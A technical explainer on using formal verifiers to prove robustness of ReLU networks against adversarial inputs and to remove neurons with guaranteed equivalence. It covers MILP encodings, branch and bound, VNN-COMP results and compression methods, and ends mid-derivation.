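# Using formal verification to simplify neural networks and to harden them against adversarial inputs

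## What a verifier can prove about a neural network

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system behaves as stated on every input from a given set, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. For a neural network, the set is usually infinite or too large to check one input at a time, so a proof has to be based on the network's weights. A program called a verifier takes a network and a property, and either proves that the property holds for every input in the set or returns an input on which it fails. Engineers use verifiers, among other purposes, to find parts of a network that they can remove with a guarantee about the result, and to make a network resist inputs that an attacker has crafted to fool it.

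### Networks, attacks and compression

Most of this work concerns ReLU networks, which are chains of layers that all perform the same two steps. A layer first forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and adds a constant to each. Then it replaces every negative result with 0. In the notation of Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, layer i turns the previous layer's output zᵢ₋₁ into

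zᵢ = max(0, Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where z₀ is the input, the matrix Wᵢ holds the weights, the vector bᵢ holds the constants, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. The function max(0, x) is the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, and one entry of a layer is a neuron. A neuron is active when its weighted sum is positive, so that the sum passes through unchanged, and inactive when the sum is negative and the output is 0. In a classifier the last layer produces one score per class, usually without a ReLU, and the highest score determines the answer. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the whole network is a single linear function. Verifiers exploit this fact constantly.

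An attacker can often make a classifier of this kind give a wrong answer by changing an input too slightly for a person to notice. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Attack programs search for such inputs. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the network's error, then returns to the allowed region if the step left it. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack may have missed one.

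Pruning and quantization make networks smaller. Pruning removes weights or whole neurons. For example, in *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks*, Le and Cao (2026) set the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero and then retrain the network to recover its accuracy. Quantization stores the network's numbers with fewer bits, in the extreme case one bit per weight, which represents +1 or −1. Either step can change the function the network computes, and testing can detect the change only at the test inputs.

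### The question a verifier answers

A property consists of a condition C on the input and a condition P on the output. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem for a network f as deciding whether f(x) satisfies P for every x that satisfies C. In practice, a verifier looks for a counterexample, which is an x that satisfies C while f(x) violates P. If none exists, the property holds.

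The property that researchers check most often is local robustness. A network N is locally robust at an input x, for a perturbation radius ε, if

argmax N(x′) = argmax N(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here argmax picks the class with the highest score, and ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single input value. For an image with brightness values between 0 and 1, a radius of 2/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. With ten classes and c as the class of x, the formula becomes nine inequalities, N(x′)ᵢ − N(x′)꜀ ≤ 0, one for each other class i. An x′ that makes any of these differences positive is a counterexample.

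A proof of local robustness covers only one image and slight variations of it. It does not show that the class is right, since a network can assign the same wrong class to all of them. Researchers therefore check each image in a test set and count those that the network both classifies correctly and provably keeps in the same class under such variations. According to Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, verifiers for global robustness, which covers all inputs, cannot handle networks as large as local verifiers can.

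Other questions take the same form. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified the ACAS Xu networks, 45 prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 5 inputs and 300 ReLU neurons. One of the properties was that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Here C is a large region of flight situations, and there is no attacker. Two networks can also be compared this way, by joining them into one network that outputs the difference of their results and checking whether any input pushes that difference past a stated limit.

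### Intervals, exact encodings and case splits

The method that needs the least computation is to pass intervals through the network. Suppose every value entering a layer lies between a known lower and upper limit. The largest possible weighted sum uses the upper limit wherever the weight is positive and the lower limit wherever it is negative, and the smallest sum does the reverse. ReLU then turns an interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Repeating this layer by layer gives an interval for each output. The whole process takes roughly as much computation as running the network a few times, which is little enough that some developers train networks against these bounds. If the lower limit for the correct class is above the upper limits for all the others, the network is robust on the whole input set.

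Interval arithmetic can give loose bounds because it discards the relations between values. For example, a network might have one input x between 0 and 1, two neurons that both compute ReLU(x), and a third that outputs the ReLU of the first minus the second. The first two are always equal, so the output is always 0. Interval arithmetic assigns [0, 1] to each of them, hence [−1, 1] to their difference and [0, 1] to the output. An output of 1 would require the first neuron to be 1 and the second to be 0 for the same x, which the intervals don't rule out. Interval arithmetic therefore can't prove that the output never exceeds 0.1.

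An exact encoding keeps the relations. A mixed-integer linear program is a system of linear constraints in which some variables may take only whole-number values, and standard solvers either find a solution or prove that there is none. The weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLUs need special treatment. For a neuron with weighted sum x, output y and known limits l < 0 < u on x, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, introduce one variable a that is either 0 or 1, with four inequalities:

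- y ≤ x − l(1 − a)
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≥ 0

When a = 0, the last two constraints force y to be 0, and the second requires x ≤ 0, so the neuron is inactive. When a = 1, the first two force y to equal x, and the fourth requires x ≥ 0, so the neuron is active. The user adds constraints for the input set and for a violation of the property. Any solution of the full system is a counterexample, and proving that no solution exists proves the property. In the small example, the first two neurons never have a negative sum on [0, 1], so the encoding sets both equal to x and needs no binary variables for them. Their difference is x − x, so the output is always 0.

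Mixed-integer programs can take very long to solve, but letting the variable a take any value between 0 and 1 turns the system into an ordinary linear program, which solvers handle quickly. The four inequalities then describe a triangle around the bent line of the ReLU, in which y is at least 0, at least x, and no higher than the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). No smaller convex region contains the bent line between l and u, but the triangle includes pairs of x and y that the real neuron never produces, so a solution of the relaxed system may be spurious.

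Branch and bound fixes this by dividing the problem into cases. Liu and colleagues describe the loop that the leading tools share. The verifier computes bounds for all neurons and stops if these already prove the property. Otherwise it looks for a solution of the relaxed system that violates the property. If there is none, the property holds. If there is one, the verifier runs it through the real network, and the search ends if the violation is genuine. If the violation is spurious, the approximation was too loose, so the verifier picks a neuron that could be either active or inactive and creates two subproblems, one for each state. The loop then starts again on both with tighter bounds.

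The small example shows the effect if x ranges from −1 to 1 instead. Each of the first two neurons can then be active or inactive. At x = 0 the triangle allows each of them any output from 0 to 0.5, so the relaxed system can set the first to 0.5 and the second to 0, and the verifier again cannot rule out an output above 0.1. The verifier can then split on the first neuron. If that neuron is active, x is at least 0, so the second neuron is active too and the difference is x − x = 0. If it is inactive, x is at most 0 and both neurons output 0. The difference is 0 in both cases, so one split is enough to rule out an output above 0.1.

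These methods differ in what they guarantee. A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if it always settles the question given enough time. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete, since they can fail to prove a true property, as above. In theory, the mixed-integer encoding is both sound and complete, though actual programs also have bugs and rounding errors. The same is true of branch and bound for ReLU networks, since after enough splits every neuron has a fixed state and no approximation remains. In practice, users set a time limit, and a run that reaches it ends in a timeout, which is neither a proof nor a counterexample. An unproven image is therefore not necessarily vulnerable, and many published percentages count only proofs.

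### Why neurons that can switch drive the cost

A ReLU neuron is stable on a set of inputs if it is provably always inactive or always active there. The verifier replaces an always-inactive neuron with 0 and an always-active one with its weighted sum, so only unstable neurons need a binary variable or a split. With n unstable neurons, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, and each is a separate linear problem. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. Katz and colleagues made such networks tractable by postponing the splits. Their algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear programs, so that it can temporarily violate a ReLU constraint, correct the violation later, and split only if correction fails. Many of the neurons never needed a split.

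The number of unstable neurons depends on the weights and on the size of the input set, because a larger radius widens every interval. Liu and colleagues measured both effects on a convolutional network with 1.9 million parameters, which they trained in four different ways on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. At a radius of 0.1, the version with 92.1% stable neurons took 4.0 seconds to verify, and the version with 48.4% took 20.6 seconds. When they doubled the radius, they could prove the version with more stable neurons robust on 46.3% of images, down from 96.6%.

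The four versions compute different functions, so stability may not explain the whole difference in time. ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, gives a cleaner comparison. It rewrites a network to make stable neurons unstable without changing the function, and the same property becomes harder to verify. Two networks with identical behaviour can therefore differ greatly in how hard it is to prove anything about them.

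Probably no algorithm can verify every ReLU network quickly. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem for these networks is NP-complete, which places it among a large class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built a test set in the annual verification competition from another of these problems, 3-SAT, which involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical clauses. Each network has one input between 0 and 1 per logical variable and a single hidden layer. One part of that layer evaluates the clauses, and the other part raises a second output above 0 whenever an input is neither 0 nor 1. The formula has a solution exactly when some input brings the first output to at least 1 and keeps the second at or below 0. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve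 every 3-SAT formula quickly.

### What verifiers can handle now

The verification competition VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020 and is the best public measure of the field. Its organizers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of one network, one property and one time limit. Whoever proposes a set of instances chooses the time limits, which may total at most six hours per set, for example 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

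*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 25 sets of instances. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million and included fully connected, convolutional and residual networks as well as small transformers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 instances in the main track, 1,493 with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample. It computes bounds that are linear functions of the input, which preserve some relations that intervals lose. It tightens these bounds by gradient ascent on a graphics processor and uses them within branch and bound. The organizers noted that the best tools were converging on this design.

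A year later, the main track had grown to 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won again and settled 3,164 of them, or 93.8%, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report. Close behind, with 3,108, came Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The winner's results varied widely between sets:

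| Set of instances | Type of network | Parameters | Time limit per instance | α,β-CROWN settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | fully connected | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | fully connected | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| ViT (small images) | vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | convolutional, weights of ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 36 of 45 |
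| CIFAR-100 (small images) | residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (small images) | residual | 3.6 million | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | convolutional | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |

The overall share is 93.8%, but it drops to 90.9% without safeNLP, whose tiny networks account for nearly a third of all instances. However, for the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT sets, the proposers had removed the instances that a simple bound computation could already prove, so a random image would be easier to verify than the instances that remained.

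A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN settled every instance. But some of those properties let the attacker alter only a single pixel, which probably leaves most neurons stable. The transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, yet 77 of their 200 instances stayed open. Their attention layers contain smooth curves and products in place of simple bends, and these are harder to enclose between straight lines. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, though no other entrant got beyond 123. The proposers had filtered out the images on which an attack succeeded, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. On the traffic-sign networks, which are an extreme case of quantization, all 36 answers were counterexamples, and no tool proved any of the networks robust at any radius in the set.

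SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant, shows how much case splitting contributes. It runs a PGD attack and then computes linear bounds without any splits. It settled 1,551 instances, a little under half of the total. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 properties, while the best tools proved 139.

Anyone certifying a whole classifier has to consider the time needed to verify an entire test set. Le and Cao allowed α,β-CROWN five minutes per image on small residual networks and checked only 100 images for each network. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen reduced the time by verifying similar images together, starting from an intermediate layer where their values are closer together. On fully connected and convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, this cut the average analysis time from 13 hours to 5. Batches that are too large are counterproductive because merging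 the input sets makes more neurons unstable.

The largest such run in the 2026 report covered six convolutional networks that had been trained specifically to be provable. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. Of the 60,000 attempts, 2,994 (about 5%) timed out. Kaulen then chose 60 instances for the competition, deliberately favouring hard ones and including 18 that had timed out. The winning tool settled 38 of the 60. Timeout rates varied between networks. One CIFAR-10 network classified 85.37% of the unaltered images correctly. At a radius of 2/255, the verifier proved robustness on 60.28% of the images and timed out on 14.33%, so the true share that were both correctly classified and robust could be anywhere between 60.28% and 74.61%.

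## Removing neurons without changing the network's output

The strongest guarantee a smaller network can come with is that it computes the same function as the original. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, call two networks with functions f₁ and f₂ equivalent if their outputs agree on every real-valued input. For most purposes it is enough that they agree on an input domain D:

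f₁(x) = f₂(x) for every x in D

This condition is exact equivalence on D. An MNIST image consists of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1, so D is the set [0, 1]⁷⁸⁴, and the two networks may differ on inputs outside it, such as an image with a brightness of 5. D contains far more than handwritten digits, including any pattern of grey noise.

Two networks that are exactly equivalent on D have the same accuracy on any test set from D, both overall and on each class, so the smaller one needs no retraining. Ordinary pruning can keep overall accuracy roughly constant while disproportionately reducing accuracy on a few classes. Within D, exactly equivalent networks also have the same adversarial examples, and a robustness proof for one holds for the other, so exact removal makes a network smaller without making it more or less robust.

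### Deleting, merging and folding

Stable neurons make exact removal possible, because each is either always 0 on D or always equal to its weighted sum. In a layer with input values z, neuron i outputs hᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·z + bᵢ). Neuron j of the next layer gives hᵢ the weight vⱼᵢ and has the constant cⱼ. Serra and colleagues' algorithm, LEO (Lossless Expressiveness Optimization), deletes neurons, merges them and folds whole layers.

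A stably inactive neuron can be deleted along with all its incoming and outgoing weights. Its output hᵢ is 0 on all of D, so vⱼᵢhᵢ is also 0 and nothing else in the network has to change. A neuron whose incoming weights are all 0 can also be deleted. Its output is the constant max(0, bᵢ), so adding vⱼᵢ·max(0, bᵢ) to each cⱼ keeps the network's output the same.

Merging applies to stably active neurons with linearly dependent weights. Suppose that wᵢ = Σₖ αₖwₖ, where neuron i and all the neurons k are stably active. Each output is then simply a weighted sum plus a constant, which gives

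hᵢ = Σₖ αₖ(wₖ·z) + bᵢ = Σₖ αₖ(hₖ − bₖ) + bᵢ = Σₖ αₖhₖ + (bᵢ − Σₖ αₖbₖ)

Neuron i is therefore redundant given the neurons k. To delete it, LEO adds αₖvⱼᵢ to each weight vⱼₖ and adds vⱼᵢ(bᵢ − Σₖ αₖbₖ) to cⱼ. The pseudocode in the 2020 paper mistakenly has a plus sign in place of the minus sign, but the paper's proof has the correct sign.

Folding removes a layer in which every neuron is stably active. Such a layer computes Wz + b with no ReLU, so the next layer's weighted sums, with weight matrix V and constants c, become

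V(Wz + b) + c = (VW)z + (Vb + c)

The next layer can then take z directly, with VW as its weights and Vb + c as its constants. Folding always removes neurons but can add weights. For example, a layer of 10 neurons between two layers of 100 uses 2,000 weights, but the direct connection that replaces it uses 10,000. Serra and colleagues did not expect whole layers of a trained network to be stable unless D is very small.

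A network with two inputs x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, shows how the operations work. It has four hidden neurons and the output 5a + b + c + d:

- a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1)
- b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1)
- c = ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ + 1)
- d = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The weighted sum of a is largest at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where it is exactly 0. So a is always 0 and can go, even though it has the largest outgoing weight. The sums of b and c never fall below 1, which makes both neurons stably active. The incoming weights of c are twice those of b, so α = 2, the bias correction is 1 − 2·1 = −1, and c = 2b − 1. Neuron d is unstable, since its sum ranges from −1 to 1, and it has to stay. The output becomes

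5·0 + b + (2b − 1) + d = 3b + d − 1

with two hidden neurons instead of four. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 both networks output 6. With the misprinted plus sign, c would become 2b + 3 and the output would be 10.

Which neurons can be removed depends on the domain. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0, which is outside D, the original network outputs 24 and the reduced one outputs 14. On a smaller domain where x₁ is never less than x₂, d would also be stably active, and the whole layer would fold into 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 2, leaving no hidden neurons.

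### Querying one neuron at a time

When every input has its own fixed range, interval arithmetic finds all the stable neurons in the first hidden layer, because each input occurs only once in a neuron's sum. Neurons in later layers receive values that depend on one another, so finding all the stable ones requires a verifier or an optimization solver.

Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, built a tool called NNSimplify that searches for stably inactive neurons. It begins with simulation, since a single input that activates a neuron rules it out. They ran 20,000 random inputs through each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which left 1,069 of the 13,500 hidden neurons as candidates. NNSimplify then sends one query per candidate to a verifier, in this case Marabou, to check whether any input makes the neuron's output positive. Each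 query includes only the layers up to the candidate, because later layers can't affect it. This keeps the queries for early layers small. All the queries can run in parallel.

With a limit of four hours per query, Marabou proved that 535 candidates were removable, found a counterexample for 15 and timed out on 519. NNSimplify removed only the 535 proven neurons, an average of 4% of all hidden neurons. Most networks lost between 11 and 15 of their 300. The often-quoted figure of 10% is for the best network, which lost 29. Some of the candidates that timed out are probably removable too, since 97% of the settled queries ended in a proof, but even if all of them were, the average would rise only to 7.8%.

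The guarantee also has a small gap. Marabou can't express the condition that a value differs from 0, so the queries checked whether the output could reach 0.01 or more. A proof therefore shows only that the neuron's output stays below 0.01, and deleting a neuron that sometimes outputs 0.009 would change the network slightly. Gokulanathan and colleagues varied the threshold on one network and removed almost the same neurons each time, which suggests that the outputs were 0. A query about the weighted sum before the ReLU would close the gap, because the output is exactly 0 if no input can bring that sum up to 0.

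### Why regularization creates stable neurons

For each neuron, LEO uses a mixed-integer encoding of the earlier layers to find the largest and smallest weighted sums that any input in D can produce. The solver can stop early once it finds either an upper bound below 0, which proves the neuron is stably inactive, or an input with a positive sum, which proves it is not. The test for stably active neurons is the same with the bounds and signs reversed.

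Serra and colleagues tested LEO on fully connected MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers of 25, 50 or 100 neurons each, training 31 networks for every setting. The settings differed in the strength of ℓ1 regularization, which adds the sum of the weights' absolute values, times a constant, to the quantity that training minimizes. Without regularization, LEO found no stable neurons at any width and removed nothing. The averages for width 100 were:

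| ℓ1 constant | Accuracy | Removed, layer 1 | Removed, layer 2 | Share of hidden neurons removed | Stably active, layer 1 | Stably active, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.00% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 98.14% | 18.6 | 11.1 | 14.9% | 11.1 | 18.0 |
| 0.0005 | 97.14% | 36.7 | 24.9 | 30.8% | 35.7 | 57.7 |

The weaker regularization slightly improved accuracy and made 15% of the neurons removable. The stronger regularization doubled that share but lowered accuracy by about 0.9 percentage points. The narrower networks showed the same pattern. At width 25, for example, LEO could remove 8.3% of the neurons at the setting with the best accuracy, and 22% with five times as much regularization.

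The effect comes from the balance between a neuron's weights and its constant b. Let P be the sum of a first-layer neuron's positive weights and N the sum of the absolute values of its negative ones. If every input is between 0 and 1, the neuron's sum can range from b − N to b + P. The neuron is stably inactive if b + P ≤ 0 and stably active if b − N ≥ 0. A neuron that reads 784 pixels has so many weights that P and N are usually much larger than the magnitude of b, in which case some noise patterns activate the neuron and others deactivate it. For example, if 392 positive weights average 0.03, P is about 12, and b would have to be below −12 for the neuron to be stably inactive. ℓ1 regularization shrinks the weights but not b. In the experiments, it made the weights orders of magnitude smaller than b, so the sign of b alone often determined the neuron's state.

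Training probably reinforces this. A neuron that is inactive on every training image has no influence on the classification error, so the error no longer changes its weights. The penalty still shrinks its incoming weights towards 0, while b stays negative, so a neuron that was at first inactive only on the training images ends up inactive on the whole domain.

All of the reduction came from deleting neurons and none from merging them, even though the networks at the strongest setting in the table had about 93 stably active neurons and only 62 stably inactive ones. The likely reason is that linear dependence is certain only if a layer has more stably active neurons than inputs. Otherwise, it would require a coincidence among the trained weights. The first layer had 36 stably active neurons and 784 input pixels, while the second had about 58 and received input from the roughly 63 neurons that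 remained in the first. Serra and colleagues suggested training networks so that their weights become linearly dependent, which would allow neurons to be merged.

### One search for all neurons

LEO needed about seven minutes for a network with 200 hidden neurons because it solves separate optimization problems for each neuron. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, replaced these problems with a single search, ISA (Identifying Stable Activations). ISA relies on instability being much easier to prove than stability. One input that activates a neuron and one that doesn't are enough to show that it is unstable, and a single input can provide this evidence for many neurons at once.

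ISA keeps a set P of neurons that no known input has activated, and a set Q of neurons that every known input has activated. It then looks for an input that removes as many neurons as possible from the two sets:

maximize Σ pᵢ (over i in P) + Σ qᵢ (over i in Q), where pᵢ ≤ sᵢ and qᵢ ≤ 1 − sᵢ

The encoding's binary variable sᵢ is 1 when neuron i is active. The variables pᵢ and qᵢ are also binary: pᵢ is 1 when the new input activates neuron i in P, and qᵢ is 1 when it switches off neuron i in Q. Each round with a positive maximum removes at least one neuron from P or Q. Once the maximum is 0, no input in D can remove another neuron, which proves that every neuron left in P is stably inactive and every neuron left in Q is stably active. A network with n hidden neurons therefore needs at most n + 1 rounds. In practice, ISA runs the solver only once and updates both sets whenever the solver finds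 a new input.

ISA uses two shortcuts to save time. Before the search, it runs the whole training set through the network on a graphics processor, which removes most unstable neurons from P and Q within seconds. During the search, it runs the input values from each solution of the relaxed problem through the real network. Even if the solution is spurious, its input values belong to D, so the states they produce are genuine.

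ISA was faster than LEO's approach by a median factor of 183 on CIFAR-10, 137 on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and 83 on MNIST. The advantage grew with network size. For MNIST networks with two hidden layers, the median factor rose from 77 at width 100 to 193 at width 400. ISA's speed made it possible to examine networks with five layers of 100 neurons or two layers of 800. LEO++, a revised version of LEO, then carries out the deletions, merges and folds once per layer.

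Serra and colleagues could remove about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections from sufficiently large MNIST networks that were as accurate as unregularized ones. The share of connections is higher because removing a neuron also removes every connection to and from it. On CIFAR-10, they could remove up to 56% of the connections without a loss of accuracy. Some amount of regularization improved accuracy in 17 of 21 combinations of dataset and architecture, and in 14 of those 17 the more accurate networks could also be compressed without changing their output. However, all of these networks were fully connected, and practitioners would normally choose convolutional ones for photographs. The regularized networks also took much longer to analyse, and many runs on the largest MNIST networks hit the three-hour limit.

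ISA also finds useless connections that ordinary pruning would miss. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights first, so it can keep a large weight that has no effect because its neuron always outputs 0. Some of the connections that Serra and colleagues proved useless would have survived magnitude pruning until 99% of all weights were gone. When magnitude pruning removed as many connections as exact compression, it kept 18% of those that exact compression had deleted and removed others that may have mattered.

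An engineer willing to give up the proof can skip the solver and treat every neuron that never changes state on the training set as stable. This would have covered 32% of the neurons in the MNIST classifiers and about 41% in the CIFAR-10 ones. Around 1% of these neurons were unstable on the test set. That error is small for ordinary use, and the shortcut works for networks far too large for a solver. But test images come from the same source as training images, and an attacker can choose inputs that resemble neither. The test set is therefore a poor guide to how many of these neurons would switch somewhere in D.

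### Neurons that duplicate one another

Some redundant neurons can be found from the weights alone, without a solver or an input domain. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) groups neurons in a layer if they have the same activation function, the same bias, and the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer. By induction from the first layer, all neurons in a group have the same output on every input. One neuron can therefore replace the whole group if its outgoing weights are set to the sums of the group's outgoing weights.

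Ressi, Romanello and colleagues (2024), in *Compressing neural networks via formal methods*, relaxed this condition from equal to proportional neurons. They adapted it from lumpability, a property of Markov chains (models of random jumps between states) that allows several states to be treated as one. The extension works because ReLU preserves positive factors:

ReLU(r·y) = r·ReLU(y) for every r > 0

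If a neuron's incoming weights and constant are all r times those of a second neuron in the same layer, its output is always r times as large. The method deletes the first neuron, multiplies its outgoing weights by r and adds them to the second neuron's outgoing weights. This leaves the network's output exactly the same for every real-valued input. Finding such pairs takes only arithmetic on the weights, which needs far less computation than solving a mixed-integer program.

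The condition is also much stricter than the one for merging. In the worked example, c has twice the incoming weights of b but the same constant, so the two neurons are not proportional and lumping leaves both in place. LEO's merge is valid because both neurons are active throughout D. It would fail at x₁ = −0.75 and x₂ = 0, where b is 0.25 and c is 0, although the formula c = 2b − 1 gives −0.5. Ressi and colleagues analysed this limit for linear combinations in general. With positive factors n₁ and n₂,

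ReLU(n₁y₁ + n₂y₂) = n₁·ReLU(y₁) + n₂·ReLU(y₂)

holds only when y₁ and y₂ don't have opposite signs. The weights alone can't guarantee that, but a proof that both neurons are stably active does.

Ressi and colleagues tested neuron removal on small networks to which they had added redundancy themselves. After training each network, they overwrote most of the weights in one layer of 128 neurons with linear combinations of the rest, then retrained the other layers. The experiments therefore don't show that trained networks normally contain proportional neurons. When all weights in that layer were positive, the researchers could remove every redundant neuron without changing the output. In one network for compressing and reconstructing MNIST digits, this cut the number of parameters from 205,856 to 116,144. But as they acknowledged, a ReLU layer with only positive weights and non-negative inputs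 is already nearly linear. When the weights could have either sign, the error grew quickly with each neuron removed. Exactly proportional neurons are unlikely to arise by chance among floating-point weights, but Ressi and colleagues expect linear dependence to be much easier to find in quantized networks, where each weight can take only a few values.

### The smallest equivalent network

The worked example needs at least two hidden neurons, because a single ReLU neuron's output is flat on one side of its bend, while 3b + d − 1 slopes on both sides of the line x₁ = x₂. However, deletion, merging, folding and lumping don't always produce the smallest equivalent network. For example, a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always outputs x. LEO keeps both neurons because they are unstable, and lumping doesn't apply because their weights have opposite signs.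 But ReLU(x + 1) − 1 gives the same output with one neuron.

A method that always found the smallest network would have to solve very hard problems. Lee (2026), in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proves that it is NP-hard to compute the fewest hidden neurons with which a network of two hidden layers can approximate a given ReLU network within a given tolerance, even when the networks have one input and one output. The tolerance applies to the error accumulated over the whole input space, so the two outputs may differ considerably on a small region. The proof again relies on 3-SAT and converts any formula into a network and a tolerance. A network without hidden neurons is close enough if the formula has no solution, but otherwise the approximation needs at least d + 2 hidden neurons, where d is the number of inputs.

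Lee's theorem concerns approximation, but part of its construction also covers exact equivalence. From a 3-SAT formula, Lee first builds a network that outputs 0 everywhere if the formula has no solution, and otherwise outputs 1 on some small region and 0 far away from it. If the network always outputs 0, it has an exact equivalent with no hidden neurons. Otherwise it doesn't, because a network without hidden neurons is linear and can't rise from 0 to 1 in only one place. Finding the smallest exact equivalent is therefore at least as hard as solving 3-SAT. These networks are worst cases built for the proof, and trained networks may be easier to minimize. Allowing a small error can make many more neurons removable, but by Lee's theorem it doesn't make the smallest network easy to find.

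## Smaller networks proven to stay close to the original

Requiring exact equivalence can leave a network almost as large as before. On the ACAS Xu networks, Gokulanathan and colleagues could remove only 4% of the hidden neurons. In *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, Lahav and Katz (2021) looked for more neurons to remove among the unstable ones in the same networks. Their method replaces a neuron's ReLU with a linear function of its weighted sum, such as 0 or the sum itself. The next layer can then absorb the neuron, as in folding. If the neuron is unstable, its output is now wrong on some inputs, and the guarantee depends on what happens to that error.

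### Cancelled errors, small errors and unchanged labels

The error from removing a neuron sometimes cancels out before it reaches the output. Suppose y = ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, feeds two neurons that compute ReLU(y + 1) and ReLU(y + 2), and the network outputs the second minus the first. Setting y to 0 changes both later neurons whenever x is positive, but the output is 1 either way. Lahav and Katz call a neuron like y forward-redundant. Removing it gives an exactly equivalent network, even though y is unstable.

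Equivalence within a tolerance τ allows the outputs of two networks f and g to differ slightly:

|f(x)ᵢ − g(x)ᵢ| ≤ τ for every x in D and every output i

This guarantee is the useful one when the network's output values themselves matter. For example, if a network outputs a steering angle, an engineer can check whether the rest of the car tolerates an error of τ.

Same-label equivalence is meant for classifiers and ignores the size of the scores:

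argmax f(x) = argmax g(x) for every x in D

Neither of these properties implies the other. Lahav and Katz give an example of a small classifier with one neuron that only increases the lead of the highest-scoring label. For the input 0.5, the scores are 1.3 and 0.3 with the neuron and 1.0 and 0.6 without it. Removing the neuron doesn't change the label anywhere in the domain, but the smaller network fails a tolerance of 0.1. Conversely, if scores of 0.52 and 0.48 become 0.49 and 0.51, the network meets a tolerance of 0.05 but the label changes.

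A tolerance of τ guarantees the same label wherever the winning score leads by more than 2τ, because the winning score can fall by at most τ and any other score can rise by at most τ. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses the same inequality to extend robustness proofs from a pruned network to the original.

Same-label equivalence is enough only if the rest of the system uses just the label. Lahav and Katz would accept a drop in confidence from 80% to 60% if the label stays the same, but a system that sends every case below 70% to a person would now treat that input differently.

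### Queries about two copies of a network

To test whether a neuron is forward-redundant, Lahav and Katz build a query with two copies of the layers after it. One copy receives the neuron's true output and the other receives the linear replacement. The verifier then looks for an input on which the two copies produce different outputs or, for same-label equivalence, different classes. If no such input exists, the neuron can be removed.

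These queries are harder than the ones for stable neurons because they have to include every later layer twice, once for each network, while a stability query can stop at the neuron. Lahav and Katz therefore first use random inputs to rule out candidates, as Gokulanathan and colleagues did.

Proving that each neuron can be removed alone also doesn't prove that all of them can be removed together. Suppose the winning label leads by 0.3 on some input, and two neurons each contribute 0.2 to that lead. Removing either neuron keeps the label, but removing both flips it. A set of neurons therefore needs a joint query. Lahav and Katz ran the same-label queries only on small slices of the ACAS Xu input domain, so their results for the whole domain cover only stable neurons and straight-line replacements.

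### The best straight line for a ReLU

Suppose an unstable neuron's weighted sum x lies between l < 0 and u > 0. A line ax + b differs most from the ReLU at l, at 0 or at u, because both functions are straight in between. The best line runs below the ReLU at both ends and above it at the bend, with the same error e at all three points:

−(al + b) = b = u − (au + b) = e

Setting −(al + b) equal to b gives b = −al/2. Inserting this into b = u − (au + b) gives a = u/(u − l), and therefore

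e = b = −lu / (2(u − l))

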